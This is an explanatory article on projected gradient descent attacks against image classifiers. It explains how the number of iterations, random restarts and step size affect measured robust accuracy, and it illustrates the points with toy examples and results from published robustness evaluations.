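# Iterations, restarts and step sizes in gradient attacks on neural networks

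## What do steps, restarts and step size mean in a gradient attack?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "dog". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make it return the wrong label, even when a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack. Some study attacks because a real adversary might use one, for instance to get a malicious file past a malware detector. Others want to measure a model's worst-case behavior, which random testing does badly. For example, if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

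A gradient attack searches for the worst case using the model's derivatives, which show how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attack moves in steps, and whoever runs it chooses how many steps to take, how many times to restart from a different point, and how large each step is.

### One image and one classifier

Let x be the picture and y its true label. The picture is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. These numbers run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, which is why limits on pixel changes are often written as fractions such as 8/255. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class and picks the class with the largest logit.

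Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from a picture that the model classifies correctly and set three conditions for an adversarial example: the largest logit belongs to a class other than the true one, the new picture lies within a distance ε of the original, and it is still a valid picture. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Most work on steps and restarts measures distance with the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, an attacker may change every value in the picture, but none by more than 8 of the 255 levels. The epsilon-ball is the set of all pictures within that limit. Under the maximum norm it is a box, or a square for a picture of two pixels.

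The limit exists so that the true label stays the same. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel has changed by 8 levels. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a highly limited picture of real threats. They defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails here will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

The label itself gives an attack nothing to climb, because it stays "cat" until the moment it flips. So the attack works on a smoother quantity, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The softmax function first turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one,

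p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, L = −log p(y). It is near zero when the model gives the true class a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. Training pushes the loss down by changing the model. An attack keeps the model fixed and pushes the loss up by changing the picture.

An attack that maximizes the loss can still miss an input that the model misclassifies. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) contains a three-class example in which the model correctly classifies the point of highest loss in the ball. To illustrate with made-up probabilities, if the true class has probability 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, the model is right and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the model is wrong but the loss is only 0.80.

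### The update rule

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the move with small steps and pulled the result back into the ball each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the repeated version as projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it has been the standard attack since. Its update is

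xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

Here xₜ is the picture after t updates, and ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is exactly zero). The step size α (alpha) is how far each pixel value then moves. Π is the projection, which returns the picture to the epsilon-ball if the step has left it. For the maximum norm, the projection works on each pixel value separately. It lowers any value more than ε above the original to the original plus ε, raises any value more than ε below to the original minus ε, and moves anything outside 0 to 255 to the nearest end of that range. If the attack starts at the original picture and makes a single update with α = ε, the rule reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

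Using only the sign of the gradient for each pixel suits the maximum norm, which gives every pixel the same allowance. For small moves, the loss rises fastest when every pixel uses all of its allowance. Mądry and colleagues add that the step size is easier to choose when each step moves each pixel by a known amount.

A toy case shows the rule at work. Take a picture with two pixels, of values 100 and 150, whose true label is "cat". The perturbation budget is 8 and the step size is 3. Write a and b for the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the classifier computes

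z(cat) = 1.5 − 0.2a + 0.05(b − 4)², z(dog) = 0.

The model predicts "cat" when the cat logit is above zero. At the start, a and b are both 0, the cat logit is 2.3 and the probability of "cat" is 0.91. The gradient of the loss is 0.018 in the first pixel and 0.036 in the second. Both are positive, so the attack raises both pixels by 3.

| Update | Signs of the gradient | After the step | After projection | Cat logit | Loss |
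|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (100, 150) | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | +, + | (103, 153) | (103, 153) | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +, + | (106, 156) | (106, 156) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | +, − | (109, 153) | (108, 153) | −0.05 | 0.72 |

By the third update, the second pixel has overshot and its slope has changed sign, so the update moves it back. The same update moves the first pixel to 109, which is 9 away from its starting value, and the projection returns it to 108. The cat logit is now slightly negative and the model outputs "dog". A single step of the full size 8 would have ended at (108, 158), where the cat logit is 0.70 and the model still correctly outputs "cat".

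### Iterations, step size and restarts

The number of iterations, N, is how many updates one run of the attack makes. The attack on the toy picture fails with N = 2 and succeeds with N = 3.

The step size α interacts with N. With α = 1, the same attack needs eight updates, because the first pixel must move all the way to 108 one level at a time. With α = 8, it never succeeds, because the second pixel keeps jumping between 150 and 158 and misses the narrow band in the middle where the model makes a mistake. Early papers set α and N together by rule of thumb. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps (10 for ε = 8), which they judged enough to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 in a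 ball of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their hardest test took 20 steps of 2 levels in a ball of 8. A step schedule is a rule that changes α during the run. Auto-PGD, a later variant, uses one that halves α when progress slows.

A restart is another run on the same picture from a new starting point, usually a random point in the ball, and R is the number of runs. Suppose the toy attack can make only two updates. It fails from the original picture, but from (103, 155) it moves to (106, 152) and then, after a projection, to (108, 155), where the cat logit is −0.05 and the model misclassifies the picture. Recent tests still use restarts. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20-step PGD with a random start and several restarts.

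An input counts as broken if any run breaks it. If one run over 100 pictures breaks numbers 1 to 40 and a second breaks numbers 31 to 60, the first alone leaves 60 pictures unbroken and the second alone leaves 70. Together they leave 40, which is the figure to report. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to count the same way across different attacks, picture by picture, instead of quoting the success rate of whichever attack did best on average.

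The same logic applies within a run. A fourth update takes the toy picture from (108, 153) to (108, 156), which the model again classifies correctly. An implementation that checks only the last picture would record a success for a three-step run and a failure for a four-step run. One that checks after every step would record a success for both, and it can stop once it has found an adversarial example.

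### What an attack costs

Each update needs one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An attack with N iterations and R restarts needs up to N × R gradient computations per input. The strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, comes to 2,000 per digit. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. By that estimate, one PGD step takes about as much compute as classifying three images. In measurements from *SDM* (2026), the total compute for PGD and three similar attacks was almost exactly proportional to the number of iterations.

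Papers often shorten the settings to a label such as PGD-10×5, for 10 steps and 5 restarts. The label can understate the number of runs. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses five restarts for each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, so its PGD-10×5 means ten runs and 100 gradient computations, plus a one-step attack.

The computation adds up quickly on large test sets. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1,000-step attack on the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes as many passes through the network as training on ImageNet for 100 epochs (100 times through the whole training set). *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes the same computation as an obstacle to adversarial training,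 in which developers train a model on adversarial examples and so must run an attack at every training step.

Stopping at the first success avoids much of this computation on a weak model. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4. The attack succeeded on the median picture after three iterations. Stopping there takes three gradient computations, while running to a fixed limit of 1,000 iterations takes 1,000. Since the attack succeeds on nearly every picture when the model is undefended, stopping early saves nearly all of the computation. Yet Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, does not check for success and always runs to the limit.

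Stopping early saves less on a robust model, because the attack runs all its steps on every picture it fails to break. One of the defended ImageNet models in the same study, a ConvNeXt-L, classified 77.5% of clean pictures correctly and 58.2% after an attack of up to 1,000 steps. On the test set of 50,000 pictures, the attack took 29.1 million iterations in all, even with early stopping. Only about 35,000 of these, roughly a tenth of one per cent, were spent on the pictures it broke, which needed 3.6 iterations each on average. Without early stopping the attack would have needed about 38.7 million iterations, so the check saved only a quarter.

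This computation limits researchers more than attackers. Carlini and colleagues say there are few reasonable situations in which an attacker could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

### What a surviving picture proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The true figure is the share for which no picture in the epsilon-ball fools the model, but in general nobody can compute it for realistic networks. The toy ball can be checked by hand because it holds only 17 × 17 = 289 pictures with whole-number pixel values. Exactly three of them fool the classifier: (108, 153), (108, 154) and (108, 155). A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the number of pictures in its ball at ε = 8 has about 3,780 digits.

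So evaluators search for adversarial examples. Anyone can check an example the attack finds by running the model once, but if the attack finds none, one may still exist. Pictures with missed examples are wrongly counted as robust, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. On the toy picture, an attack with α = 8 never finds an adversarial example, however many steps it takes, so the model appears robust.

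Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack reaches. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. They re-tested several published defences with stronger attacks. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% at ε = 8 for PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% at ε = 2 for an ImageNet defence that cleans up the image before classifying it. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, they could establish only that the true figure was below the 47% measured in the first evaluation.

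Longer runs alone did not produce those collapses. Uesato and colleagues relied heavily on a method that estimates the slope from the model's outputs without computing a gradient, which helps where a defence has made the gradient useless (gradient masking). More steps, more restarts or a better step size can only fix failures caused by searching too little or too clumsily. But an evaluator can fix those failures without inventing a new attack, and a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without N, R and α.

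## How does attack success change with the number of iterations?

In a typical run, the first step makes the network misclassify many images. Most of the attack's remaining successes come in the next ten or so steps, and robust accuracy hardly changes after a few dozen steps.

In the best-known early measurement, from 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples from a 7-step attack with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on unmodified test images was 87.3%. One attack step of size 8/255 reduced this to 56.1%, 7 steps of size 2/255 to 50.0%, and 20 steps of size 2/255 to 45.8%. The single step therefore caused three quarters of the drop from 20 steps, and going from 7 to 20 steps added about a tenth of that drop.

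These three figures do not quite form a single curve of accuracy against iterations, because the single-step attack uses a step of size 8, while the first step of a longer run moves each pixel by only 2 levels. The 7-step attack was also used in training, so the 50.0% may overstate the model's robustness. The group chose 20 steps as its hardest test because other settings did not lower accuracy much further.

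In the same paper, Mądry and colleagues took one test image at a time, started PGD from 20 random points in the epsilon-ball, and plotted the loss after every update. The loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a few steps. On CIFAR-10 the 20 curves lay close together, and they levelled off at a much lower loss on an adversarially trained model than on an ordinary one.

### Runs of up to 1,000 steps

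Later work tested more iterations. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tuned PGD against a CIFAR-10 model they had trained with 500,000 extra unlabeled images. They tried 20, 40 and 60 steps at each of three step sizes, with five runs per image, and counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the image at any step of any run. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues attacked the same model and eleven others from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, with up to 1,000 steps.

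Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, compared attacks of 100 and 1,000 steps on two models of the same size. One was trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the model's weights. The other was their own design (FLSS), which adds random noise to an inner layer and takes a vote over 100 of the resulting predictions.

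The table gives ε and the step size in pixel levels out of 255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Model | Tested by | Dataset | ε | Step size | Runs | Steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on 7-step PGD | Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 56.1 |
| Same model | Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7, 20 | 50.0, 45.8 |
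| Wide ResNet with extra data | Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1.3 | 5 | 20, 40, 60 | 63.4, 62.8, 62.6 |
| Same model | Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2.6 | 5 | 20, 40, 60 | 62.9, 62.5, 62.5 |
| Same model | Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5.1 | 5 | 20, 40, 60 | 62.9, 63.0, 62.8 |
| Same model | Doldo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 500, 1,000 | 62.02, 62.01 |
| ResNet-18 with AWP | Addepalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | fixed | 1 | 100, 1,000 | 53.92, 53.87 |
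| ResNet-18 with FLSS | Addepalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | fixed | 1 | 100, 1,000 | 54.61, 54.55 |
| ResNet-18 (R18_ddpm) | Doldo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 500, 1,000 | 59.61, 59.61 |
| Improving_edm | Doldo and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 500, 1,000 | 45.02, 44.93 |

In the grid from Carmon and colleagues, tripling the number of steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at the smallest step size and by 0.1 at the largest. At the largest step size, accuracy rose slightly from 62.9% with 20 steps to 63.0% with 40. Extra steps cannot cause a rise, since a picture broken by step 20 stays broken, so the difference must come from different random starts or from rounding. When the group repeated an identical attack, accuracy varied by about 0.05 points.

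This model allows a rough comparison over a much wider range of step counts. A single run of 20 steps, with a step size of 1.8 levels, left accuracy at 63.1%. The run of 1,000 steps by Doldo and colleagues, with a nearly equal step size of 2 levels, left it at 62.0%. Accuracy was therefore about one point lower with fifty times the computation, and going from 500 to 1,000 steps broke one more picture out of 10,000. Doldo and colleagues ran both lengths on seven CIFAR models. The second 500 steps broke 18 more pictures out of 70,000, and none on four of the seven models.

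The AWP model gives a similar result from 100 steps onward. The 900 extra steps on each surviving picture took about 4.9 million gradient computations in total and broke a net five more pictures. For the noisy FLSS model, a change of 0.06 points is small enough to be chance.

### What sets the length of the climb

Suppose first that the loss is exactly linear inside the epsilon-ball, with slope gᵢ at pixel value i. The best attack moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. PGD from the original picture has moved each value by tα after t steps, or by ε if that is smaller, so it has raised the loss by

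min(tα, ε) · Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

If the loss were linear in the input, it would rise in a straight line for ε/α steps and then stay flat. With α = ε/4, it would stop rising after the fourth step. With α = ε, it would reach its maximum in one step, so the fast gradient sign method would be as good as any longer attack. Mądry and colleagues saw something close to this at small ε, where the loss was often linear enough for the one-step method to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

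Curvature can increase the number of iterations an attack needs. If the slopes change at a constant rate, the gradient after a change δ is g + Hδ, where g is the gradient at the original input and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Inside the ball, the slope at pixel value i can change by at most ε · Σⱼ |Hᵢⱼ|. If |gᵢ| is larger than this for every i, no slope changes sign anywhere in the ball, and PGD still reaches the corner with the highest loss in ε/α steps. If |gᵢ| is smaller for some pixel values, their slopes may change sign as the other values move, and the attack then has to reverse direction on those pixel values.

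In the toy picture from the previous section, the first pixel's slope never changes sign. The slope of the cat logit in the second pixel starts at size 0.4 and can change by up to 0.8 within the ball, which is enough to reverse its sign.

A larger ε therefore makes the attack take more iterations, because each pixel has further to move and the sign of its gradient has more chances to change along the way. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial examples in directions opposed to the gradient at the original image, and agreement with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. A one-step attack follows only that first gradient, so it moves away from such examples.

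A useful measure of a run is Nα/ε, the total distance a pixel can travel in units of the perturbation budget. A pixel that starts at the wrong edge of the ball must travel two units to reach the other. On CIFAR-10, the 7-step attack from 2017 allows 1.75 units and the 20-step attack allows 5. The smallest step size in Carmon's grid allows only 3.2 units in 20 steps, and it gained the most from extra steps.

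Some differences between datasets come from differences in the ratio of total step length to the ball's radius. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3, a ratio of only 1.3. Accuracy under a single run was still falling at that point, from 93.2% at 40 steps to 91.8% at 100. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so the limits on valid pixel values halve the distance they have to cross. Even so, a pixel that goes the wrong way needs up to 30 of the 40 steps to come back.

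When Doldo and colleagues fixed the step size at ε/4, successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With the same ratio of step size to ε, the dataset made little difference to the early part of the curve of attack success against iterations.

The ratio alone does not determine attack success, because curvature differs between models. Carmon and colleagues attacked two models with 20 steps of 0.003 and with 20 steps of 0.007, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their own model kept 63.1% accuracy under both attacks. TRADES, an earlier adversarially trained model, kept 56.6% with the smaller steps and 55.8% with the larger ones. Step size may not account for the whole gap, because the attack with smaller steps also differed in always starting from the original image.

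### Early successes and a thin tail

Robust accuracy is the fraction of images still classified correctly under attack, so its curve also depends on how close each image is to being misclassified at the start. An image's margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The attack succeeds on an image at the first step that makes its margin negative.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack can lower the margin of any picture by 3.0 in four steps, by 3.4 in ten, and by at most 3.5 however long it runs. Pictures with a margin under 3.0 break within four steps, and those above 3.5 never break. Only pictures with margins between 3.4 and 3.5 break after the tenth step, and few pictures fall in so narrow a band. Real pictures differ in how far an attack can lower their margins, so these cutoffs are only approximate. But as long as the loss levels off early, as it did in the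 20-run plots, most pictures break early or not at all.

The few pictures that take many steps to break use a disproportionate share of the computation. On the CIFAR-100 model in the table, the 1,000-step attack of Doldo and colleagues broke about 4,030 pictures and used about 32,000 steps on them. The median was two steps per picture and the mean was eight. Nine of these pictures broke only after step 500, so they used between 4,500 and 9,000 of the 32,000 steps.

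A success at step 700 is more likely to come from an attack that kept moving around the ball until it met a small region of adversarial examples than from a margin that shrank smoothly. On this CIFAR-100 model, most unsuccessful runs were still reaching new points after 1,000 steps. On the four models where the second 500 steps produced no new successes, the average unsuccessful run had begun to repeat its own path within 45 steps, so its later steps could not find anything new.

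### What a flat curve proves

A flat curve does not show that the attack has found all the adversarial examples, because the curve must level off whether the attack is good or useless. If the evaluator counts a picture as broken once any step breaks it, a longer run from the same start can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. The measured value can never go below the true robust accuracy, so it eventually levels off. On the toy picture, the attack with α = 8 has a flat curve from the first step because it never breaks the picture, although the ball contains three adversarial examples.

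An accuracy curve that levels off at zero is an exception, because no stronger attack could lower it further. Carmon and colleagues tested one model that had no adversarial training and classified 96.4% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.3% under an attack with 20 small steps and to 0% under their tuned attack.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made a more careful argument that accuracy levels off above zero. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures. The runs ended at points far apart from each other, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find much higher losses than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. They also tried the loss from an attack by Carlini and Wagner. After 30 steps with it, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 46.8%, slightly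 higher than the 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

This is decent evidence that different PGD runs give similar results on those models. An evaluator wants to know whether any point in the ball fools the model, and the plateau does not establish that. The concentrated values are cross-entropy losses, and the model can correctly classify the point where that loss is highest, as the three-class example in the previous section showed.

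The inference fails for the AWP model. A run of 1,000 steps left accuracy at 53.87%, and ten restarts of 100 steps left it at 53.92%, so neither more steps nor more restarts seemed to matter. Addepalli and colleagues then combined six attacks of 100 steps each, and accuracy fell to 49.80%. About 400 of the 10,000 test pictures had adversarial examples that the 1,000-step run had missed. Four of the six attacks replace cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between classes. Two of the six use Auto-PGD, which also changes the step schedule, so the combined result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the loss alone.

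Changing the schedule while keeping the loss can also strengthen an attack after more steps stop helping. On the ResNet-18 model R18_ddpm, robust accuracy under PGD was 59.61% after both 500 and 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD, with the same cross-entropy loss and a total of 500 steps split over five starts, lowered it to 58.38%. Some of that gain comes from the extra starts, but plain PGD reached only 59.34% when Doldo and colleagues let it jump to a new random start each time it began to repeat itself. On five of the seven CIFAR models, however, the same Auto-PGD did worse than plain PGD, so it had not found the optimum there either.

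Doubling the number of steps is a common check on an evaluation, and both the AWP model and this one would have passed it. The check can reveal that a run is too short, but not that the problem is the loss or the schedule.

The gap between an attack's plateau and the best known figure varies widely. Doldo and colleagues compared their 1,000-step results with those of RobustBench, which uses an ensemble of attacks. On ImageNet, four of the five models came within one point of the ensemble's figure, while the gaps reached up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. Doldo and colleagues suggest that PGD with a fixed step size gives tighter estimates on larger images. However, the ImageNet models also faced half the perturbation budget, 4/255, and the loss has less room to curve within a smaller ball. Either difference could explain the smaller gaps. The ensemble's figures are also upper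 bounds, so the true gaps may be wider.

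## How much do random restarts add?

Once runs level off, an evaluator can use the remaining computation for new random starting points. In early measurements, this lowered robust accuracy by nearly three percentage points on MNIST and by a few tenths of a point on a CIFAR-10 model, though a very large number of restarts may lower it further. Choosing the starting points deliberately, or aiming each run at a different wrong class, has usually lowered accuracy more than adding random starts.

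The 2017 experiment with 100,000 random starts per picture, described in the previous section, suggests that restarts add little. Mądry and colleagues ran it on five pictures from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball seems to contain many separate peaks of about the same height, so a new start usually leads to a different peak with a similar loss.

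Restarts mattered a good deal in the same paper's test of the adversarially trained MNIST model. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.3.

| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

The model classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly. One run of 40 steps lowered that by 5.6 points and twenty runs lowered it by 8.4, so twenty runs fooled the model on 50% more digits than one. The 40-step runs were short for so large a ball, but that can't be the main reason restarts helped, because with 100 steps, twenty runs still lowered accuracy by 2.5 points more than one run.

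### Why similar losses can hide different outcomes

The histograms and the accuracy figures are compatible because an attack's success depends only on whether the label changes. With two classes, the label changes when the probability of the true class falls below one half, which means the loss rises above 0.693. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the final losses for one picture follow a bell curve centred on 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On a histogram that covers several units of loss, this would look like a single spike. Yet about 7% of runs end above 0.693 and change the label. One run will probably fail, but twenty runs have a 78% chance of at least one success.

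The value of restarts depends on where the cluster lies as well as how wide it is. If the same narrow curve were centred on 0.30, the boundary would be almost eight standard deviations away, and 100,000 restarts would almost certainly not cross it.

With ten classes, the predicted label is always correct when the loss is below 0.69 and always wrong when it is above 2.30. Between these values, as in the three-class example from the first section, the loss does not determine the label, so two runs that end at the same loss can produce different labels.

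Few pictures have a cluster that straddles the boundary. At 100 steps, the extra nineteen runs changed the outcome for 2.5% of the MNIST digits. Five digits drawn at random would include none of these 88% of the time, so histograms for five pictures give very little information about how often restarts matter. Mądry and colleagues noted that the final losses were more tightly clustered on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which fits the smaller effect of restarts in the CIFAR-10 measurements below.

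### The chance that a run succeeds

Fix the picture, the model, the loss, the number of steps and the step size. If the model itself has no random component, the outcome of a run depends only on its starting point. A run then breaks the picture with some probability p, and separate runs are independent. The picture survives R runs with probability (1 − p)ᴿ, and the expected robust accuracy over n test pictures is

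A(R) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ.

Images with p = 0 survive every run and images with p = 1 break on the first, so the curve falls as R grows only because of images with p between 0 and 1.

Take an invented test set of 100 pictures. No run can break 50 of them, and every run breaks another 40. Five pictures have p = 0.3 and five have p = 0.01. The expected numbers of survivors are:

| Runs | p = 0.3 (5 pictures) | p = 0.01 (5 pictures) | All 100 pictures |
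|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.95 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 54.7 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 51.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Each tenfold increase in computation breaks fewer new pictures than the last, about 3.8, then 2.8, then 1.8. An evaluator who compared 10 runs with 20 would see the figure fall from 54.7 to 54.1 and might reasonably stop, even though four more pictures can be broken.

If each run breaks a picture with probability p, breaking it with 95% probability takes about 3/p runs. The exact number is 9 at p = 0.3 and 299 at p = 0.01. So we learn almost nothing from R runs about pictures whose p is far below 1/R.

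Restarts are also an inefficient way to reach the last few pictures. If the evaluator allows up to 1,000 runs per picture and stops at the first success, the 100 pictures take about 50,560 runs. Of those, 50,000 go to the 50 pictures that no run can break.

The probability p depends on the attack as well as the picture. If every run with the cross-entropy loss gets stuck in the same way, p is zero for that attack, and more restarts won't help even though the ball contains adversarial examples. This probably happened with many of the roughly 400 breakable pictures that the long run missed on the AWP model in the previous section.

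Adversarial training gets restarts without extra computation, because each picture gets a new random start every time training comes back to it. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues used a single random start per picture in each training step.

### From twenty restarts to a thousand

In its developers' tests with 40-step runs, the CIFAR-10 model trained with 500,000 extra unlabeled images (listed in the previous section's table) had a robust accuracy of 62.7% after 2 runs, 62.5% after 4, 62.4% after 8 and 62.3% from 14 to 20 runs. Going from about 5 runs to 20 therefore lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points, or 20 images in 10,000.

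Even with a curve this flat, many more pictures could be breakable. Suppose that 2% of the test pictures each had a 0.001 chance of being broken by any one run. Going from 5 runs to 20 would lower accuracy by 0.03 points, less than the 0.05-point difference between repeated runs of the same attack. A thousand runs would break 63% of these pictures and lower accuracy by 1.3 points. The developers warned that many more steps or restarts might reduce the figure further, citing an experiment on a different CIFAR-10 model.

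That model comes from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained it adversarially on a version of ImageNet shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, then for five more epochs on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under 100 steps from one start. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then attacked it with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts and measured 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test pictures.

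Taken at face value, the restarts gained 4.3 points where five times as many steps had gained 0.2. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not say that the 57.2% comes from the same 1,000 pictures, and a subset of that size is a noisy sample. The standard error of the 52.9% is

√(0.529 × 0.471 / 1,000) = 0.016,

or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points either way. The drop is 2.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The gain from restarts could still be anywhere between about 1 and 7 points.

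On the full test set, Croce and Hein later measured 54.92% for the same model with AutoAttack, and Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reached 54.76% in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. So if the 57.2% refers to the full test set, the single run missed adversarial examples for at least 2.4% of the pictures. Mosbach's 52.9% is another 1.9 points lower. His subset may have been harder than average, which would take a deviation of only 1.2 standard errors, or his restarts may have found adversarial examples that the other attacks missed. I would not read the 52.9% as evidence for the second explanation without a run on the full set.

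### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator limited to 100 steps per picture can use them for one long run or several short ones. The better choice depends on why the attack fails.

Splitting a fixed number of steps into several short runs helps when success depends on the starting point, and hurts when the attack needs many steps from any start. Suppose a run breaks a certain picture with probability 0.10 after 20 steps and 0.18 after 100. Five independent runs of 20 steps break it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, more than double the chance for one run of 100. If the attack needs 60 steps to reach the decision boundary of another picture from any start, five runs of 20 steps always fail and one run of 100 always succeeds.

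*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2025) compares one 100-iteration run of its Probability Margin Attack with two or five runs that divide the same 100 iterations. The attack raises the gap between the largest wrong-class probability and the true-class probability. One run gave the lowest robust accuracy on each of the six models compared, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. On the first CIFAR-10 model, for example, accuracy was 67.72% with one run, 67.80% with two and 68.18% with five.

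Splitting 100 steps into shorter runs weakened the attack slightly, by 0.01 to 0.08 points for two runs of 50 and by 0.23 to 0.46 points for five runs of 20. On these models, 20-step runs apparently fail more often because they are too short than because they start from a bad point, and at 50 steps the two causes nearly balance. The test did not cover larger total numbers of steps, where each of the five runs could be long enough to level off. In one such comparison, on the AWP model, ten runs of 100 steps did almost exactly as well as one run of 1,000.

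### Starting points that change the output

Two random starting points in the ball differ at nearly every pixel, but the classifier may compute almost the same logits for both.

Suppose a logit is linear in the input, with slopes of equal size at all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The best perturbation moves every value by ε in the direction that helps the attack. A random start moves each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, and most of the contributions cancel. The random start typically changes the logit by 1/√(3 × 3,072) = 1/96 of the best possible change.

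Output-diversified initialization (ODI), an earlier method that Liu and colleagues build on, spreads the starting points out in the space of logits instead. For each restart, the attack draws a random weight w(c) between −1 and 1 for every class c. Beginning at a random point in the ball, it takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

x ← Π( x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Σ_c w(c) · z(c)) ).

The ordinary attack then starts from the resulting point. If the weights are negative for "cat" and positive for "dog", the attack on a cat picture starts where the cat logit is already low and the dog logit is high. Another draw of the weights might raise the frog logit instead. Each restart usually needs two to ten extra gradient computations.

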